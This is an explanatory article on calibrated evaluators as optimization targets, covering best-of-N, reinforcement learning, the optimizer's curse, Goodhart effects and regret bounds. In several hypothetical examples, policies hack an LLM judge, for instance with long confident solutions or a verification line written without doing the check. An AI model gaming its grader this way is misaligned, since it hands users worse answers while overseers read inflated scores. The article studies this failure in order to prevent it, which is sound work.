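# Is a well-calibrated evaluator enough to make a safe optimization target?

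## Evaluators, calibration and what it means to optimize against a score

An evaluator is anything that scores the output of an AI system. It can be a model trained for the purpose, a general language model instructed to grade, or an ordinary program that compares answers with a key. Developers use evaluators to measure how good a language model is, and also to improve it, either by training it towards outputs that score high or by generating many outputs and keeping the one with the top score. Either method makes the score an optimization target. An evaluator is calibrated if its scores behave like probabilities, so that about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are good. Calibration is an old idea in forecasting, but what it guarantees when the score is an optimization target is a newer question.

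In our running example, a language model called the judge receives a math problem and a candidate answer. It returns a score S between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct. True quality, Y, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if wrong. The policy is the model that writes the answers, and the base policy is that model before it is optimized against the judge.

### Where the scores come from

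For most tasks, developers cannot optimize true quality directly, so they train against a substitute, or proxy. Human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, and properties such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm.

The classic proxy is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and engineers fit a model that gives each answer a number r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. As Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only differences in r matter, so adding the same constant to every r changes nothing. A raw reward of 2.3 therefore doesn't indicate how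 likely the answer is to be correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) read one strong reward model's output as a probability and got 0.90, where the true rate was 0.47.

A language-model judge needs only a prompt and no preference data of its own. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask their judge "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" and take the probability it assigns to the option "correct". For a judge that grades on a scale, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the expected score, which is the sum of each possible grade times its probability. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5, so expected scores distinguish answers more finely than single grades would.

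Programmatic checkers are the simplest evaluators. In Lambert's example, the problem is to add up all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Unit tests do the same for code. But a checker needs a reference answer or a test, which proofs and explanations usually lack.

Developers now combine these. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced conventional reward models with the policy itself, which judges outputs using rubrics (written grading criteria), although Lambert finds that such judges tend to trail dedicated reward models on benchmarks. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also suggest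 that their developers used rubric-like criteria in training, though they document the practice only in part.

### What calibration promises

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define perfect calibration relative to a distribution of cases. In the notation used here, for every score s that the judge gives,

E[Y | S = s] = s.

To test calibration, one collects all the answers that scored 0.8, checks them against the key, and sees whether 80% are right. Calibration describes the group of answers that share a score, so two calibrated judges can score the same answer differently. Gopalan and Hu remark that two calibrated forecasters can likewise put the chance of rain on the same day at 60% and 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

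Real judges are only roughly calibrated, so one needs a measure of the error. The usual procedure sorts answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. A plot of the second against the first is a reliability diagram. A calibrated judge lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Suppose the judge grades 100 answers and uses only three scores:

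| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.08. This judge is too confident at the top and too harsh at the bottom.

A second judge that returns 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of exactly 0, because 60 of the 100 answers are correct and its single bin has no gap. It is better than the first judge by this measure, but it is worthless as a reward because it gives good and bad answers the same score, so an optimizer can't use it to improve the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but never use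 it to decide a comparison.

Two other measures, AUROC and the Brier score, distinguish the judges. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It measures only ranking. The three-score judge has an AUROC of about 0.74, and the constant judge has 0.5, which is chance. The Brier score is the mean of (S − Y)², so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets its best expected Brier score only by giving the true probabilities. The three-score judge gets 0.202 and the constant judge 0.240, so the Brier score correctly ranks the three-score judge as better.

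The measures also respond differently to recalibration. If an engineer relabels the first judge's 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.1 as 0.25, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score improves to about 0.193. The AUROC stays at 0.74 because relabelling does not change which answers the judge prefers. Most methods for "calibrating" a judge amount to this kind of relabelling, which is easy to do.

Tiny changes in the scores can also change ECE greatly. Suppose a judge gives 0.6001 to every correct answer and 0.5999 to every wrong one, and 60% of answers are correct. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 0.6 separates the two groups, and the ECE is about 0.48. With four equal bins, both groups fall in the same bin, and the ECE is close to 0. In both cases, the judge ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. An ECE figure means little unless the bins are known, and papers rarely justify their choice of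 bins.

### Two ways to optimize

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) names best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning as the two usual methods for optimizing a reward model's score.

Best-of-N is the simpler method. The policy writes N answers to one problem, the judge scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. With N = 1 there is no optimization, and a larger N means more optimization pressure.

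Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the policy generates a group of answers to the same problem, often eight. The judge scores them, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Over many steps, the policy shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly. The constant judge gives every answer the same score, so no answer is above or below average and the scores don't change the policy.

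Most implementations add a penalty for moving too far from the base policy. The quantity that training maximizes becomes, on average,

S − λ · KL(policy ‖ base policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over answers that the trained policy writes, p being the probability of an answer under the trained policy and q its probability under the base policy. The ratio p/q is the density ratio. An answer that has become 20 times more likely contributes log 20, about 3. With λ = 0.001, the value in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, that costs 0.003, so a very small advantage in score can pay for a twentyfold rise in probability. A larger λ holds the policy closer to its starting point. In either case the penalty depends only on distance, and an answer's correctness does not enter into it.

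Both methods optimize for high scores, but an answer can score high either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a learned reward model, which raises estimated reward without genuine improvement. For example, a policy may learn to write long, confident solutions because the judge overrates them. Overoptimization begins when further optimization still raises the score but lowers true quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has become better at earning the score even on new problems, but the score was the wrong target.

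*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) recounts a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only in the degenerate case where either the proxy or the true objective is constant. The theorem concerns which policies exist. It doesn't establish whether best-of-16 sampling or a few hundred steps of training will reach a bad one, which matters more in practice.

### What "safe" should mean

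Calling a score a safe optimization target can mean two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The first requirement is that a selected output's score should not overstate its true quality. If the selected answers have an average score of 0.95, at least 95% of them should be correct. This matters to anyone who acts on the score, for instance by skipping a human check.

The second demand is that more optimization should not make true quality worse. The share of correct answers should not fall as N grows or training continues, whatever the scores are.

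Neither demand implies the other. If a judge gives every correct answer 1.0 and every wrong answer 0.5, best-of-N picks a correct answer whenever the sample contains one, so accuracy can only rise with N. But the winner still scores 0.5 when all N answers are wrong, so the winners' average score overstates their average quality. Conversely, a judge might give 0.3 to short answers, of which 80% are correct, and 0.4 to long ones, of which 50% are correct. Its scores don't overstate quality, but selection favours the long answers, so accuracy falls towards 50% as N grows. The constant judge meets both demands under best-of-N but doesn't help select better answers, so a safe target isn't necessarily useful.

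A calibrated score equals average quality by definition, which seems to meet the first demand, but this holds only for the population on which the score was calibrated, and optimizing changes that population. Suppose the judge is calibrated on the base policy's answers, and that of 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9, 900 are correct and 100 contain a polished error that the judge misses. Training then makes the polished errors ten times as common and leaves the correct answers as frequent as before. Now only 900 of the 1,900 answers scoring 0.9 are correct, or 47%, although the judge has not changed. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar limit in medicine, where a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over all patients but very inaccurate for a small group with a particular history. A doctor sees that group only as often as it occurs, whereas an optimizer may end up sampling almost entirely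 from the cases its evaluator misjudges.

This does not show that calibration always fails under optimization, since the example assumes a policy that moves towards the judge's errors, and not every policy will. The question now matters in practice because developers have begun to propose calibration as a remedy. Agnihotri and Kapoor call it "the missing ingredient" in learned rewards. They argue that a calibrated reward can be compared across problems and can indicate uncertainty where an ordinary judge would be confidently wrong. But their definition also requires the match between score and accuracy to "keep holding as the policy changes". That is a much stronger requirement than the equation above, and ordinary calibration does not guarantee it. They tested it by tracking their judge during training, which they say nobody had done before. Earlier work had measured judges' calibration,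 if at all, on fixed benchmarks, using answers that no optimizer had selected for their scores.

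## When calibration survives selection

If a judge is exactly calibrated on a pool of answers and the selection uses only its scores, the highest-scoring answer is on average as good as its score indicates, however many answers it beat. This is the best argument for calibrating an optimization target. The argument needs careful wording because statisticians use "unbiased" for two different properties, and only one of them has this effect.

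### Two kinds of unbiased score

For the moment, let true quality Y be a number on an open scale, like the merit of an essay, instead of 1 or 0. A score can be unbiased given the truth:

E[S | Y] = Y.

Among all essays whose true quality is 2, some score 1 and some score 3, but the average score is 2. Calibration reverses the condition:

E[Y | S] = S.

Among all essays that scored 2, true quality averages 2.

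People want a measuring instrument to have the first property, and engineers can test for it by scoring essays of known quality. But someone choosing an essay knows the scores but not the essays' quality, so the second property is the relevant one.

An imperfect score S cannot be both calibrated and unbiased given the true quality Y. If it is unbiased, then E[S | Y] = Y, so E[SY] = E[Y²]. If it is calibrated, then E[Y | S] = S, so E[SY] = E[S²]. If both hold, the mean squared error E[(S − Y)²] = E[S²] − 2E[SY] + E[Y²] is zero, so the score always equals the true quality. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) gives the same result for Bayes estimators, which estimate a quantity by its average given the data. If a judge makes errors but is unbiased, the options it scores highest will be worse on average than their scores.

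### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

Suppose that true quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the judge's raw score is true quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. The raw score is then unbiased for any given true quality. If we draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest raw score, that score averages about 3.55, because the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51 and raw scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The winner's true quality averages only about 1.77, because half the variance in raw scores is noise, and so on average half of any high raw score is noise too.

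The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples, in which every alternative has a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. The curse weakens when the alternatives' true values differ, though less than the original paper indicated. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures for that case after a reader found an error in the simulation. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the corrected average overstatement is 0.54 instead of 0.22, even though the best alternative has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

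The general proof compares the winner with the alternative that has the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as this best alternative's score, and its true value is at most as high. So the winner's gap, meaning its score minus its true value, is at least as large as the best alternative's gap. The best alternative's gap averages zero because the scores are unbiased given the truth, so the winner's gap averages zero or more.

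Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. The analyst starts from a prior, a distribution of true values before any scoring, and a description of how noisy the scores are. Bayes' rule then gives the average true value for each observed score, and the analyst ranks the alternatives by that average. In the example, it is exactly half the raw score. Halving the scores calibrates them, and the overstatement disappears at every N:

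| Candidates | Best raw score | Best halved score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The calibrated score meets both requirements for a safe target. It doesn't overstate the winner's quality, and the winner's average quality never falls as N grows. Any exactly calibrated score meets the second requirement when the candidates are independent draws from one pool, because the winner's average quality then equals the average of the highest of N scores, and adding a candidate can't lower the highest score.

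Halving every score changes the winner's expected value but not which candidate wins. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. The decision can change, however, when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate has a raw score of 2.0 with a noise variance of 1, and another has 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25. With the same standard normal prior, dividing each raw score by 1 plus its noise variance gives expected values of 1.0 and 1.2, so the second candidate is the better choice despite its lower raw score.

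All this depends on the prior. If true quality had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the correct adjustment would be to divide raw scores by five. Someone who kept halving them would expect 1.40 from the best of 100 candidates and get 0.56. Abram Demski once argued that Bayesian reasoning prevents this kind of disappointment, but withdrew the claim because the prior can be wrong. Demski (2019) explains in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a Bayesian estimate is free of predictable error only according to its own prior. Calibration is a safer requirement because one can check it against outcomes.

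The assumption matters most for extreme scores, the ones selection favours. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting the results of product experiments at Meta, where teams launch the changes that tested best. The method allows for occasional very large effects, so it adjusts extreme results less the larger they are. With the example's variances, its formula subtracts about 0.8 from the raw score of 3.55, whereas halving subtracts 1.77. The smaller correction is sensible if the pool contains a few outstanding candidates, but in the all-normal example it would leave most of the winner's curse uncorrected.

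Mudd and colleagues also clarify when a correct prior is enough. Selection requires no further correction if each experiment tests a different change drawn from the population that the prior describes, but correction is needed if a team tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful tests. The same problem arises if a judge scores one answer 100 times and keeps only the highest score. Each halved score is calibrated on its own, but the highest of them averages 1.25 while the answer's true quality averages 0. Keeping only the maximum discards the information about the answer in the other 99 scores.

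### Which selections preserve calibration

*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft's advertising business, contains a condition that covers all these cases. A is 1 if an item survives selection and 0 if it does not. True quality, Y, is again 1 or 0. The quantity to follow is the error Y − S, which is negative when the score, S, was too high.

Take all items with a given score S. The average of (Y − S)·A over them equals the share that survives times the survivors' average error. By the definition of covariance, it also equals Cov(Y − S, A | S) plus the average error of all the items times the share that survives. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by that share gives

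E[Y − S | A = 1, S] = E[Y − S | S] + Cov(Y − S, A | S) / Pr(A = 1 | S).

If the score was calibrated before selection, the first term on the right is zero. The survivors are then calibrated exactly when the covariance is zero at every surviving score, meaning that survival is uncorrelated with quality among items with the same score.

Calibration survives selection that depends only on the score. For example, a threshold at 0.9 keeps every item scored 0.95, whether good or bad, so the proportion of good items at that score doesn't change. Calibration also survives best-of-N selection if the other candidates' scores give no information about a candidate's quality beyond what its own score gives. Scoring the same answer repeatedly breaks this condition. Comparing answers to the same problem can also break it when the judge is calibrated only across problems, because the scores together indicate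 how hard the problem is.

Calibration can also survive when a selector uses more than the score. If S is the exact probability of a good outcome given certain information, a selector that uses only that information has no evidence about quality that S doesn't already account for.

Calibration fails when selection uses evidence of quality beyond the score. In a worked example from Somani and colleagues, 1,000 items have a score of 0.10 and 100 of them are good, so the score is calibrated. A selector with better information keeps 200 items, of which 40 are good. That is 20% of the survivors, twice the rate their score predicts. The calibration error of 0.10 equals the covariance between being good and being kept, 0.02, divided by the survival rate of 0.2.

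This failure is harmless for anyone worried about overstatement, because the score has become too pessimistic. In the earlier example of polished errors, the covariance between correctness and survival is negative, so the score becomes too optimistic. Of 1,000 answers scoring 0.9, suppose selection keeps all 100 wrong ones and only 90 of the 900 correct ones. Dividing the covariance, −0.081, by the survival rate, 0.19, gives −0.43. The survivors' accuracy is therefore 0.9 − 0.43, or 47%, the same as in that example.

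A score can look badly calibrated after selection because of the score itself or because of the selection, so Somani and colleagues split the survivors' average error into three parts. Inherited error is the average error before selection. Composition shift occurs when the score's error already varied by score level and selection changes the mix of high and low scores. Residual shift is the covariance effect, a change in quality among items with similar scores.

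Over all 100 of its answers, the three-score judge from earlier has an average error of −0.02, because its harshness on low-scored answers offsets most of its overconfidence on high-scored ones. If selection keeps only the 50 answers that scored 0.9, of which 80% were correct, the error becomes −0.10. Of this, −0.02 is inherited and −0.08 is composition shift, and recalibrating the judge beforehand would have prevented both. If selection instead keeps just 20 of those 50 answers, and only 12 of the 20 are correct, the error is −0.30. The additional −0.20 is residual shift, which earlier recalibration can't remove because the judge was no worse on the full pool than before.

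### An advertising system that lost its calibration

*Lost in the Funnel* studies a production system that scores how likely an ad is to be relevant to a search query. Filters then remove most of the ads, and the rest enter an auction where the scores help decide which ones appear. The researchers defined relevance by a written rubric rather than by clicks, so they could label ads that no user saw and measure calibration at each stage.

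The model's output was well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.016 in one region and 0.019 in the other. After the filters, the ECE was about 0.078 and 0.081, although the model had not changed. Among the highest-scoring ads, the share of relevant ads was 6 to 24 percentage points below the score.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE at model output (basis points) | 156 | 185 |
| ECE after filtering | 784 | 809 |
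| ECE after filtering, with refitted scores | 314 | 234 |
| Average error after filtering (percentage points) | −7.3 | −7.8 |
| of which inherited | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| of which composition shift | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| of which residual shift | −7.5 | −7.0 |

Residual shift accounts for nearly all of the error (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Among ads with similar scores, the filters let through the less relevant ones more often. A developer who had tested the model only at its output would have found nothing wrong.

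To correct this, the researchers recalibrated the scores on about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters. They used isotonic regression, a standard method that replaces each score with a corrected one without reversing the order of any two ads. In a 20-day randomized test, the recalibrated scores cut the ECE before the auction by 60% and 71%. The number of ads shown fell by 3.1% and 9.2%, and users clicked on ads slightly more often. Revenue did not change measurably.

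A simulation on public data supports the explanation. Somani and colleagues trained one model to predict clicks on ads, calibrated it, and then selected ads using a second model that predicted purchases. When both models had the same information, selection moved the average error by 39 to 81 basis points. When the second model also had information withheld from the first, selection moved it by 680 basis points in one direction or 770 in the other, depending on whether selection favoured high or low purchase predictions. Refitting on the selected ads cut the ECE by about 90% in both cases.

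The small shift with shared information should in theory have been zero, but a trained score only approximates the true probability, and the second model picked up some of what the first had missed. The direction of the shift can also be hard to predict. On a second dataset, of short videos, favouring high predictions and favouring low ones both made the scores too pessimistic.

The researchers recommend refitting periodically because corrected scores change which ads win, so later survivors differ from those used for the fit. The advertising case is easier than training a language model in one respect, since a filter can only remove ads from an existing pool, whereas a policy under training generates new answers.

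### What calibration guarantees a decision maker

The advertising auction used scores as probabilities, which calibration is supposed to permit. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) state two guarantees for anyone who acts on a perfectly calibrated prediction, whatever their loss function. The first, "no surprises", is that their average loss matches what they would calculate by taking the predictions at face value. The second, "no regrets", is that no other rule based on the predictions alone would give a lower average loss.

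Suppose a company can have a person check each answer at a cost of 1, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs 20. If the judge is calibrated on the answers the company receives, an unchecked answer with score S has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − S), so the company should skip the check whenever S exceeds 0.95. Unchecked answers scoring 0.97, for example, will cost 0.6 each on average. A company with different costs can use the same scores with its own threshold. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a rain forecast. If carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, one should take the umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain, exactly as if the forecast were the best possible.

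The guarantee weakens gradually as calibration gets worse. With losses on a bounded scale, the most that any decision maker could gain by reinterpreting the scores is between roughly the square of the ECE and roughly the ECE. So whenever scores are miscalibrated, some decision maker could gain by reinterpreting them. But the gain and the ECE are both averages over the whole pool, and even when the ECE is small, the error can be large among the few outputs that win at large N.

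Both guarantees also stop holding if the pool changes. Suppose selection has lowered accuracy to 80% among answers scoring 0.97. Each unchecked answer with that score now costs the company 4 on average, four times the price of the check it skipped because of the score.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Exact calibration on the original pool removes only the regressional mechanism.

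The regressional effect is another form of the optimizer's curse. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. With a calibrated score, the goal instead equals the score plus an error that averages zero at every score, so the winner is, on average, as good as its score. Selection can still miss the best candidate because the score is inexact. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's quality is 1.77 and the best candidate's is 2.51. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, and they are right about this loss of quality, which only a more accurate judge can recover.

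In the extremal effect, optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the metric tracked the goal. The learned relationship may have been too simple, or it may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design limit. Suppose the base policy writes one-page solutions, and the more detailed ones are more often correct. A judge can learn this pattern and be calibrated. Forty-page solutions are so rare under the base policy that they have almost no weight in E[Y | S = s], so the judge could be wrong about every one of them and still appear calibrated. If a policy learns to write at that length, its solutions no longer come from the distribution on which the judge was calibrated.

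The causal effect requires someone to intervene, not just select. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the metric without teaching the students anything. Suppose correct solutions often end with a line verifying the result, and the math judge scores such solutions higher. Among the base policy's answers, the higher score is justified and best-of-N benefits from it. But if training teaches the policy to add the line without doing the verification, scores rise and accuracy does not. Calibration describes how scores and quality occur together in a pool, so it doesn't determine what happens when someone changes the features the score depends on.

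The adversarial effect arises when another party with different goals responds to the metric. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Suppose someone wants wrong answers accepted, knows which ones the judge overrates, and submits only wrong answers that score 0.95. All of the submitted answers are wrong, even if 95% of ordinary answers with that score are correct. In terms of the covariance condition, the submitter selects directly for low quality.

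A defender of the Bayesian remedy can reply that a good enough prior would produce correct scores even for forty-page solutions, empty verifications and hostile submitters. Demski grants that such a prior would eliminate every Goodhart effect, but only by assuming that its designers had already modelled all of them. Learning from outcomes can't replace such a prior, because it corrects frequent errors but leaves rare extremes uncertain. *AISC team report* (2023) adds that the best-scoring actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. There, the score depends most on the prior, and designers have the fewest outcomes to check it against.

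## How best-of-N turns a rare error into a common one

No real evaluator is exactly calibrated, and best-of-N sampling can multiply a small calibration error by as much as N. An error too rare to show up in testing can therefore determine most of the outputs users receive.

### The N-fold limit

Suppose the base policy gives a particular answer to a problem with probability p. Best-of-N can return this answer only if at least one of the N draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most N·p, however high the answer scores. The same bound applies to any group of answers. If 2% of the base policy's outputs contain a certain flaw, at most 10% of the outputs selected with N = 5 can contain it. In other words, the density ratio between selected outputs and base outputs never exceeds N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* as a step in a larger analysis.

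The limit also restricts how far the winners' scores can overstate their quality. With a separate bin for every score, the ECE is the average gap between score and quality over the base policy's outputs. Best-of-N selects by score alone, so for a single prompt the gap at each score stays the same and only the frequency of each score changes. No score becomes more than N times as common, which gives

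average of (S − Y) over selected outputs ≤ N × ECE.

The ECE here must be measured on the base policy's outputs for this one prompt. An ECE pooled over many prompts can be lower, because answers the evaluator overrates on one prompt can offset answers it underrates on another.

An overstatement can't be larger than 1, so the bound is informative only while N is below 1/ECE. If the three-score judge's ECE of 0.08 held on a single problem, the bound would be uninformative from N = 13 onwards. Even with an ECE of 0.01, which is lower than the advertising model's ECE before filtering, the bound is uninformative from N = 100.

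### A flaw in one output per thousand

Suppose 0.1% of the base policy's outputs for some problem are worthless but score 0.99. The evaluator is exactly calibrated on all the others. A tenth of those score 0.9, and the rest score 0.4. The ECE is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001.

A worthless output outscores everything else, so best-of-N returns one whenever the sample contains one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^N.

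| N | Chance of a worthless output | Average score of winner | Average quality of winner | Overstatement | N × ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.451 | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.896 | 0.858 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.957 | 0.331 | 0.626 | 0.990 |

Selection at first raises quality, from 0.45 to 0.86 by N = 40, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer correctly scored at 0.9. After that, quality has almost no room to improve, while the chance of selecting a worthless output keeps growing. At N = 1,000, the selected answer is worse than a single random draw, even though its average score is the highest in the table.

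Up to N = 100, the overstatement nearly equals N × ECE, so no tighter bound can hold for every evaluator with that ECE. At N = 1,000, the overstatement falls below N × ECE because many samples contain several worthless outputs, and only one of them can be selected.

A calibration test would probably miss this flaw. A test set of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no worthless outputs. Even if it contained one, chance variation could hide the effect. About 100 outputs would score 0.9, and chance alone would typically move the share of correct ones among them by 3 percentage points. That shifts the measured ECE by about 0.003, three times as much as the flaw does. As a rough rule, an overrated type of output that occurs with frequency q becomes a serious problem when N approaches 1/q, and detecting it takes a test set several times larger than 1/q.

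The damage an error does depends on where it falls on the scoring scale. If the worthless outputs scored 0.6 instead of 0.99, the ECE would be 0.0006. But a sample of 40 nearly always contains an answer scoring 0.9, so best-of-N would return a worthless output less than 0.1% of the time. Giving a score near zero to one good output in a thousand would also barely affect the quality of the outputs selected. ECE counts errors only by size and frequency, so two evaluators with the same ECE can behave very differently at large N.

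### What the regret theorems add

The N × ECE bound limits overstatement, but it doesn't determine how good the selected output will be. Huang and colleagues study this by comparing best-of-N with a better policy, the comparator, which can be hypothetical, such as a policy that always answers correctly. For one fixed prompt, the regret is the comparator's average true quality minus that of best-of-N. The regret depends on the evaluator's accuracy and on how often the base policy produces good outputs.

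The measure of accuracy is the squared reward error,

ε² = E[(S − Y)²],

averaged over the base policy's outputs. True quality can be any number in a bounded range here. When it is 1 or 0, ε² is simply the Brier score for that prompt.

The coverage coefficient C measures how rare the comparator's outputs are under the base policy. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the comparator, of each output's probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the base policy. Suppose the base policy is right 5% of the time, and the comparator produces the same correct answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one. Every correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the comparator, so C = 20.

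With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and once N exceeds a constant times C·log(1/ε), Huang and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ constant × [C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)].

Raising N reduces only the part of the loss that comes from not finding a good output. Best-of-N can't return an answer that is missing from the sample, and the rarer good answers are, the more draws it takes to get one.

The loss from the evaluator's errors grows with N. The average error over selected outputs equals the average of the density ratio times the error over base outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of ε² and the average squared density ratio. The average squared ratio over base outputs equals the average ratio over selected outputs, which can't exceed N, so the bound is √(N·ε²). Larger samples reach rarer outputs, where the error can be large even if the average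 error on ordinary outputs is small.

A matching lower bound shows that a better proof couldn't remove this growth. For any N, and any ε up to 1/4, there is a problem with modest C on which the regret of best-of-N is at least on the order of √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. In one construction, a bad output has probability 1/(2N) under the base policy, so at least 39% of sets of N samples contain it. Because the output is so rare, the evaluator can overrate it by √(2N·ε²) without exceeding a mean squared error of ε². The construction uses a different bad output for each N, so the theorem doesn't imply that quality must fall as N grows on any particular problem. It does imply that no guarantee based only on ε² and C can stay good as N grows.

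The best N balances the two costs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, C/N equals √(N·ε²) when

N = (C/ε)^(2/3),

and the regret is then about (C·ε²)^(1/3). With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this gives N of about 160 and a regret of about 0.13. If ε is 0.1 instead, the best N drops to about 34 and the regret rises to about 0.58. Since the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, these figures only illustrate how the quantities scale.

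Huang and colleagues also show that, in general, no choice of N reduces regret below order ε^(2/3). The lower limit on regret for any selection method is of order √(C·ε²), or about 0.04 in the example with ε = 0.01. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that order by selecting more cautiously.

Best-of-N does better when answers are either right or wrong. In the example with C = 20, every correct answer is 20 times as likely under the comparator as under the base policy, so the largest ratio equals the average. The loss from not finding a good output then shrinks exponentially with N, as does the chance that every draw is wrong, which is 0.9% for 92 draws at 5% accuracy. Huang and colleagues prove that a well-chosen N is then close to optimal. When quality is graded, as with essays, a few of the comparator's best outputs may be extremely rare under the base policy. The largest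 ratio is then far above the average, and this stronger guarantee is of little use.

### How far to trust the theorems

The theorems assume independent draws for one prompt, bounded quality and a known average squared error. They don't assume calibration, so their guarantees are weaker than necessary for calibrated evaluators. After relabelling, the three-score judge has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.193. If those figures held on a single problem, √(N·ε²) would pass 1 at N = 6, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Yet selecting by exactly calibrated scores can't lower average quality at any N. Squared error includes both overrating and legitimate uncertainty, as when a judge gives 0.5 to answers that are right half the time, but only overrating makes the selected answer worse. A large ε² is therefore weak evidence of danger, though ε² must be very small to be reassuring.

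Sriraman and Block object to squared error for another reason. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which outputs best-of-N selects. They instead measure how often the evaluator ranks two base outputs differently from the true reward, and they measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected output wins. By these standards, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, so they attribute the suboptimality found by Huang and colleagues to the assumptions in that analysis. The dispute is about whether another method could beat a tuned best-of-N. In both analyses, too large an N can lead to reward hacking.

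Choosing N is difficult in practice because C and ε are rarely known for a given prompt. Even if they were known, they would not be enough to determine whether the evaluator's errors are among the high scores.

### Why some curves turn down and others don't

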